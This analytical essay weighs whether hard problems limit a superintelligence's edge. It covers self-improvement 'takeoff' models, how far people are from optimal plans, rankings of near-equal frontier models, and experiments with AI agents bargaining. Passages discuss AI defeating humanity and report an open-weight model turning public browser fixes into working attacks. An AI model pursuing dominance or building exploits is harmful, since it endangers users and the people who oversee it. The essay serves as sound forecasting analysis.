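The last row is the strongest evidence for the argument from intractability. If the number of steps doubles with each extra city, a million times as much computing power adds only 20 cities. But this assumes the agent keeps using the same method. An agent that found a method needing 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ could solve 727-city problems with the original computer. Both methods are exponential, so they belong to the same broad category in complexity theory.

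The size of the largest problem that an agent can solve exactly is also a poor measure of its ability. Chess engines beat grandmasters, though neither can solve chess. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as machines and so implies nothing about the difference between them. He writes that robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution to defeat humanity. The same reply applies to Myhrvold's argument, since no human mathematician can settle every question in logic either.

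A reader of *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* pointed out that a language model can pass a packing problem to a specialised solver instead of reasoning through it in words. Defenders of the argument can answer that people can use the same solver. If a person and an AI run it on similar computers, they get similar plans, and the AI's edge on that problem disappears.

Even if a superintelligence and its rival have the same solver, the superintelligence may be better at deciding what to ask it. The essay's author replied that a traveller deciding what to pack can sometimes list everything in a spreadsheet and run a simple algorithm, but that the spreadsheet can be hard to write. For example, the traveller has to estimate how much a second jumper is worth if it might rain. Two people with the same perfect solver will pack differently if one has a better idea of what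 the trip will be like.

### From better answers to larger effects

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also rejects the idea that rewards are proportional to the quality of the answer. Besides chess and shipping, its examples include horse races, which a fraction of a second can decide, and driving, where slightly faster reactions could be enough for self-driving cars to replace human drivers.

In all these examples, a small difference has a large effect. Defenders of the view that intractability limits a superintelligence's advantage can choose examples where a small difference matters little. A farmer who applies slightly too much lime loses almost nothing, and an agency that can already vaccinate every child gains little from a perfect schedule. An essay that relies on close contests cannot show how common such contests are.

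The essay also argues more broadly from a comparison of animal brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly 11 times as many as a mouse, but isn't 11 times as capable. A human has 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans came to dominate the planet. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans and didn't come to dominate, so language, hands and accumulated culture must account for much of the difference.

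Small advantages can also compound, add up over the games of a long match, or multiply with one another. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of ten factors, such as the ability to choose good questions and to finish the work. An AI that is 5% better on each factor would produce 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as much. If output instead depends only on the slowest of ten stages, being better at the other nine doesn't increase it.

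The economics blog Noahpinion argued in 2026 that machines have become better than people at most mental tasks, yet the world remains much the same. This gives some support to those who defend a limit on a superintelligence's advantage. But the lack of change could also reflect bottlenecks outside the tasks themselves, such as factories, regulation and slow adoption by customers, or large effects that take more than a few years to appear.

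Even an AI no better than a person could have large effects if there were enough copies. The essay notes that a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years to train and is the most talented of millions of children, while a program that plays as well can simply be copied to another computer. But copies add little when they all repeat the same work or wait for the same result. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports Naam's argument that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

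### When an AI designs its successor

Naam was originally arguing against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a better one until, within a very short time, they far surpass people. He asks what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence.

Suppose a design with intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that a designer's work in a fixed period is proportional to its intelligence. A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, which takes 4 units of work. That AI can do 8 units in the same time, so its successor has an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. In general,

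Iₙ₊₁ = 2√Iₙ.

The first successor is 41% more intelligent than the AI that designed it, and the second is 19% more intelligent than the first. Intelligence levels off at 4, where an AI can do just enough work to design its equal. These gains match those in the current version of Naam's post. In an earlier version, the AI designed a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which Gwern thought absurd because the AI could copy itself.

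The ceiling depends on the assumptions. If every designer has three times as much computing power, the sequence levels off at 12 instead of 4. In a second post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam acknowledged that his curves left out hardware that becomes available over time.

The model also requires each AI to design its successor from scratch. If an AI with an intelligence of 2 can instead build on the 4 units of work that went into its own design, it adds 8 more, and the total of 12 gives its successor an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. The next two generations reach 5.09 and 6.80. This growth is steady instead of explosive, but it has no ceiling, so the AI would still surpass people whose ability stayed the same.

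Other assumptions also give slow, unlimited growth. A post from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers the case where intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time T, intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. According to the post, machine design plausibly has diminishing returns like those in chess, where each increase in computing power adds less to a program's strength than the last. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

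In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that, even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models completed only 86% without human help. But Noahpinion reports that the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's private data and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a recent acceleration in that company's progress. Both findings could be right, since AI can speed up research considerably without yet being able to do it alone.

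### How much room a better planner has

Much of this debate concerns how far an AI would be from the optimum. Its advantage over people depends just as much on how far they are from it. If people's optimality gap is h and the AI's is a, the AI's result is

(1 − a)/(1 − h)

times as good as theirs. When people are already close to the best possible plan, even a perfect AI has little to add. When people have a gap of 60% and the AI has one of 30%, the AI does 75% better, although it is still a long way from the optimum. The impossibility of finding the exact optimum would not protect people in that case, because the AI doesn't need it to win.

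How hard a problem is to approximate therefore matters more than how hard it is to solve exactly. Packing the most valuable items into a suitcase under a weight limit is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can guarantee at least 99% of the best possible value. If two travellers agree on what each item is worth and both use that algorithm, neither can do more than about 1% better than the other, however much more intelligent one of them is.

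When a problem is hard even to approximate, there is room for one competitor to do much better than another. Suppose a conference organiser wants to find the largest group of guests who all know one another. Computer scientists have proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a group even 1% as large as the largest one in every case. One organiser might find a group of 10 and another a group of 40, and neither would know whether a group of 200 existed.

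It does not ensure that anyone will find one. The theorem also applies to the AI, so both organisers might be stuck at 10. Approximation can also be hard in the worst case but easy for real organisers' guest lists. Experiments are needed to find out whether one practical method beats another by a little or a lot.

The more hard problems resist good approximation, the less reason there is to assume that human methods are already close to the best, which reverses part of the usual argument. Adams is right that hard problems would limit an AI as well as people, but the AI might still be able to do much more within those limits. Gwern's emphasis on small advantages can also mislead, because an AI's advantage could be large where people do badly.

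### How close people already are

Few studies measure how far people fall short of the optimum, because in most real tasks nobody knows it. Route planning is an exception. A tour through 1.9 million places that Nagata found by computer in October 2025 is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. No intelligence could shorten it by more than that unless the goal or the distances changed.

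In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, 48% of the military planners' plans were valid, compared with 97% of the best AI tool's. The human planners therefore seem to have had much more room for improvement, at 52 percentage points compared with the tool's 3. They probably have less room for improvement under normal conditions, because the experiment put them at a disadvantage.

Mathematics shows that people can leave a lot undiscovered even after long effort. Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in the most formal parts of the subject, where a computer can check each answer and generate unlimited practice. He cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, mathematicians had missed a proof that was possible to find. Naam adds that an AI with superhuman ability in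 mathematics does not automatically have superhuman judgement elsewhere.

In engineering design, a long record of improvement is indirect evidence of a gap between earlier designs and the optimum. According to Naam, a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s. The first computers were therefore far from the physical limits, although their designers lacked modern manufacturing methods and so faced a different problem. Naam also cites the chipmaker Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Its products improved at a roughly constant rate, with no sudden takeoff. The two observations are compatible because a designer can be far from the optimum and still approach it slowly.

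*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. The project used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, with always answering 50% earning 0.5. By the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. These "superforecasters" also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

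The superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07 by the end of the second year. Scores can't go below zero, so a superhuman forecaster could have improved on that by at most 0.07. The possible improvement may be smaller, because even someone who knows the true probabilities can't know the outcomes. If an event has a true chance p, a forecaster who knows p has an expected score of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 for a 70% chance and 0.07 for a 96.5% chance. A score of 0.07 could therefore be the best possible on one set of questions and leave plenty of room for improvement on another.

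Nobody knows how persuasive the best possible appeal would be. If a human canvasser changes the minds of 10% of listeners and an AI changes the minds of 15%, the AI has an edge of 5 percentage points, but the best possible appeal might persuade 16% or 60%. Knowing the listener could help, and Sotala cites research in which computer models judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. But changing people's minds may be much harder than judging their personalities.

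### Missing data, chaos and slow experiments

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. If someone chooses a six-digit code by rolling dice and tells nobody, any intelligence without further information has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try.

Missing information limits prediction more in chaotic systems, because small measurement errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown 1,000-fold, after about 20 days. A faster computer using the same measurements would not extend the forecast. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would extend it by only two days, and measuring it 1,000 times as accurately would extend it by about 20.

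Sotala discusses the argument that this kind of uncertainty limits what intelligence can achieve, since a planner who can't predict an action's results can't choose well. History may be as unpredictable as the weather. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have said in what way.

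Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are near it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology. People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can have thousands of variables. Even if nobody foresees a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, a good forecaster can still estimate what governments will do in the following weeks.

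Adding variables to a forecast helps only if the forecaster can find out how they behave. Klein describes an economist who predicted in some detail how unemployment would rise as Poland moved to a market economy. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. He could add that reluctance to his next model because he saw the result. An intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right, and an AI doing the same job would get no more feedback.

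Gwern suggests that an AI could control what it cannot predict, an idea usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. For example, a grid operator can pay factories to switch off when supply is short instead of forecasting electricity demand exactly. But control requires influence over the system, which a better forecaster doesn't automatically have.

Experiments also take time. Suppose developing a drug takes ten rounds, each with one month of analysis and eleven months of trials. An AI that did the analysis instantly would shorten the project from ten years to nine years and two months. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds, it would finish in four years and seven months. But if people already chose experiments well enough to need only six rounds, the AI's better choices would save just one round of trials.

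## Competition among AI systems of nearly equal ability

A drug company whose AI saves one round of trials could bring its product to market about a year before a rival without such an AI. If the rival can rent a model that is almost as good, it may save the same round and erase the first company's advantage. Several laboratories now sell models this close in ability. Such models are *near-peers*, rivals whose measured abilities differ little compared with the spread of outcomes between them.

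### How close the leading models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines AI models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at slightly more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

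The ranking of the leading models has kept changing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1's score had therefore risen two points, as much as Astra's original lead, probably because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores when new results arrive. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

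The uncertainty in the scores is larger than these differences. In the data behind Epoch AI's finding about GPT-4, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (plausible range about 158 to 170) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (about 158 to 169). The errors are probably related, since many models take the same tests, so the ranking may be more reliable than the ranges suggest. Even so, some of the 17 lead changes could be due to measurement error. A company's lead can also last longer than a model's, because the model that takes the lead sometimes comes from the same company as the previous leader.

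Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 study that found an average lag of about three months behind the best models. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or 8 index points. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months by October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the true gap may be almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that the outside companies hosting open models for the private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

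### Why a higher score is not yet an edge

Epoch AI's index uses only tests scored from 0 to 1. It excludes tests that produce Elo-style ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who would win a contest. A two-point lead on the index therefore gives no direct estimate of how often the leader would win a contract against the second-place model.

The same lead can also raise a model's expected score much more on one task than on another. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index to its expected score. Suppose that a lead of two points raises the expected score on one test from 50% to 60%. On an easier test with an equally steep curve, where the weaker model already scores 95%, the same lead raises the score only to 96.6%. The stronger model still has about a third fewer failures, which could matter a great deal if a single failure is ruinous.

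The ranking can reverse between fields. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1, the second-ranked model.

Rankings also depend on how much computation the user pays for. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, but thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it reached this score only at its most expensive setting, and that the leading models all tied at 62 one setting lower.

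A high score does not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that newer models, including the two at the top of the index, also fell short of the standard for an employee. An employer who needs that standard gains little from knowing which of the two is slightly better. The difference would matter most for a task that only one of them could do well enough.

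### What happens when AI agents bargain

Bargaining experiments measure an advantage more directly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent then negotiated in writing with a $100 budget, without consulting the person it represented.

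Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In one of the all-Opus runs, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the real goods as agreed in those deals.

Anthropic estimated the effect on prices from the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In the mixed runs, Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

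The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Customers who cannot tell that their agent is losing them money have little reason to replace it, so a better bargaining agent may not bring its seller many new customers.

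Opus and Haiku were far from equal in ability. Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 on Epoch AI's index and Haiku 4.5 scored 142.9, a gap more than three times Astra's initial lead over Fable 5.1. If the price advantage shrinks in proportion to the gap in scores, a two-point lead would bring a seller about 80 cents more on an average item, or 4% of the price. An experiment might not detect such a small advantage. If prices for similar items varied with a standard deviation of $10, researchers would need about 2,450 deals by each model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

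That estimate also assumes that the more capable model always bargains better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this assumption in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand for the product. Before counting the cost of delay, the flagship models captured 98.9% of the best possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, while the flagship models never did.

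More capable models produced more profit for the two sides to share. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one also got a larger share. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the profit as the buyer, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

Across companies, capability poorly predicted how buyers and sellers divided the profit. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, swapping their buyer and seller roles shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable but kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to another company's model.

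The strongest influence on the division was the discount factor in each agent's instructions, which any user can change for free. This factor set how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, and both sides knew both numbers. Differences in patience, as set by this factor, accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can make its agent act more patient than the firm is. They also cite a finding from an open competition with 182,812 negotiations that the instructions people wrote were a central influence on the results.

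In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling. The two results may be compatible, because a discount factor changes how much an agent loses by waiting, while an instruction to bargain aggressively mainly changes its manner.

The role an agent plays can matter more than which model it uses. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models haggle over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. The average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, but as a seller it completed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the most profit. The models ranged from the long-outdated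 GPT-3.5 to o3, so the size of these differences is weak evidence about models of nearly equal ability.

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, studied a simpler conflict, in which one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible while another tried to persuade it to give some away. Fifteen agents played one another in both roles, in 1,049 games. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount given, and the identity of the agent asking explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, these figures were 22% and 4%.

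The agents that lost least usually refused the first request. But this game rewards refusal more than a market does, since the holder can get a perfect result by always saying no, while a seller who refuses every discount loses customers. One of the best holders, grok-4.1-fast, also judged how much each holder had promised. But its readings seem reliable, since they differed from human annotators' by an average of only 22 cents on 60 randomly chosen turns.

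### How a small lead could become decisive

A seven-week lead would be worth more if AI sped up AI research. Suppose two laboratories make the same progress, seven weeks apart. If each gains one index point a month, the leader is about 1.6 points ahead. If AI research assistants later make both laboratories five times as fast, the leader will be about 8 points ahead, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It will still be only seven weeks ahead, because the second laboratory gets equally good assistants seven weeks later.

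The lead, measured in weeks, grows only if the leader gets through each stage of development faster than its rival later does. This could happen if being first brought in extra revenue that paid for more computers. As with any compounding lead, the leader would have to gain more than the rival recovers by imitation. If the leader sold its best model to everyone, the rival's researchers could use it too, and the lead would shrink.

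Seven weeks might also be enough to finish something before a rival can start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to fix their software before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. OpenAI has similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS, the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

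The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. If defenders fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 56% will still be open after seven weeks but only 12% after six months. Defenders therefore gain much more from a six-month lead over the models that any attacker can download than from a seven-week lead over the next-best laboratory.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw first still has to deliver the update before someone else exploits the flaw.

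The owner of a slightly better model can copy it and gain a small advantage many times. Suppose one agent gains an average of 80 cents more per deal than its rival, with a standard deviation of $10. It has a 53% chance of being ahead after one deal and more than a 99% chance after 1,000. But its lead after 1,000 deals would be only about $800 on goods worth $20,000, which would matter mainly to a rival with a thin profit margin.

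Copies also repeat the same mistakes. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 conversations in which it always played the persuader. When it then played the holder, it gave away 84% of its money, up from 12% before training. A firm that used thousands of copies of this agent to sell its products might not discover the problem until customers had asked thousands of the copies for refunds.

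### What works against the leader

Rivals can easily copy bargaining skill. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two agents that had never lost a game as holders. The model gave away 95% of its money before this training and 1% afterwards. An advantage that comes from better instructions, such as a more patient discount factor, is even easier to copy.

Catching up can also take less computation than leading. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 scored at its release more than eight months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh as much computation to train, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

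Customers can use more than one model. A research company could get better results by using Astra for mathematics and Fable 5.1 for software than by using either model alone. It could also leave routine steps to a cheap model. Meta designed its Muse Ember, which costs 10 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words), to do repetitive work while a larger model plans. When customers divide their spending, the company with the second-best model still earns revenue, whereas the runner-up for the Netflix Prize received nothing.

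Firms that use AI also differ in more than their models. A firm with the second-best model and a larger budget can have it work longer on each problem, which may make up for a difference of a few points. A bank with 20 years of its own loan records may predict defaults better with an ordinary model than a new competitor can with the best one.

Leading models may share weaknesses that matter more than the differences between them. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. As buyers, all four models typically opened at $225,000, and as sellers, three of them often revealed their minimum early. With two of the models, the typical price was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The study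 found that bargaining did not improve with better models, though it tested no flagship model and all four are now old. If newer models share these weaknesses, a person who knows about them could exploit both the best model and the second-best.

Knowing more than the other side doesn't reliably help an AI negotiator. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, 100 times under each condition. When only the seller knew what the buyer cared about most, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither knew the other's priorities. The seller's written reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but the seller then conceded on them without getting enough in return. The experiment used one Alibaba model, with a DeepSeek model as a check.

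An agent's success can also depend on its opponent, in which case no single ranking predicts every contest. The evidence is mixed. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a model's share of the profit depended heavily on its role and on which company's model it faced. In Sadab and colleagues' game, particular pairings of agents accounted for only 3% of the variance, so an agent that resisted one opponent usually resisted the others.

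### Has AI-assisted research lengthened any lead?

If AI assistance were already turning small leads into large ones, the leading company should be harder to catch. The rankings show no sign of this so far, as leads have been short since 2024 and three companies were within a few points of one another in October 2026. This is compatible with the evaluation organisation METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google may have sped up by a similar amount.

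The growing lag of open-weight models is weak evidence that leads are lengthening. The lag rose from about three months to four between the two general estimates, which could reflect the choice of models and dates. The lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity comes from different tests, so it does not establish a trend. Open-weight developers may also have fallen behind because they have fewer computers, whether or not AI helps with research.

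Public rankings also cover mainly models that companies have released or announced. A laboratory could use a better model for its own research for months while the published scores still showed a tie. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview before the public could. To measure the leader's real advantage, outside evaluators would need access to internal models and would need to know when each laboratory began using them.

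Evidence that small leads become decisive would include one company staying in first place for a year or more while AI did a growing share of its research and rivals took longer to match each new model. In direct contests, the leading model would have to consistently beat models of nearly equal ability when both sides had the same computing budget, had equally good instructions and took a turn in each role. Customers would also have to move most of their spending to the leader before its rivals caught up.

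The opposite view would gain support if rivals still caught up within weeks as research accelerated, if new instructions could reverse the result of a contest, and if the second-best company kept its customers without cutting its prices. A widening gap in index points would not be enough to decide between the two views, because the gap between two laboratories that stayed exactly seven weeks apart would also widen if both were speeding up.
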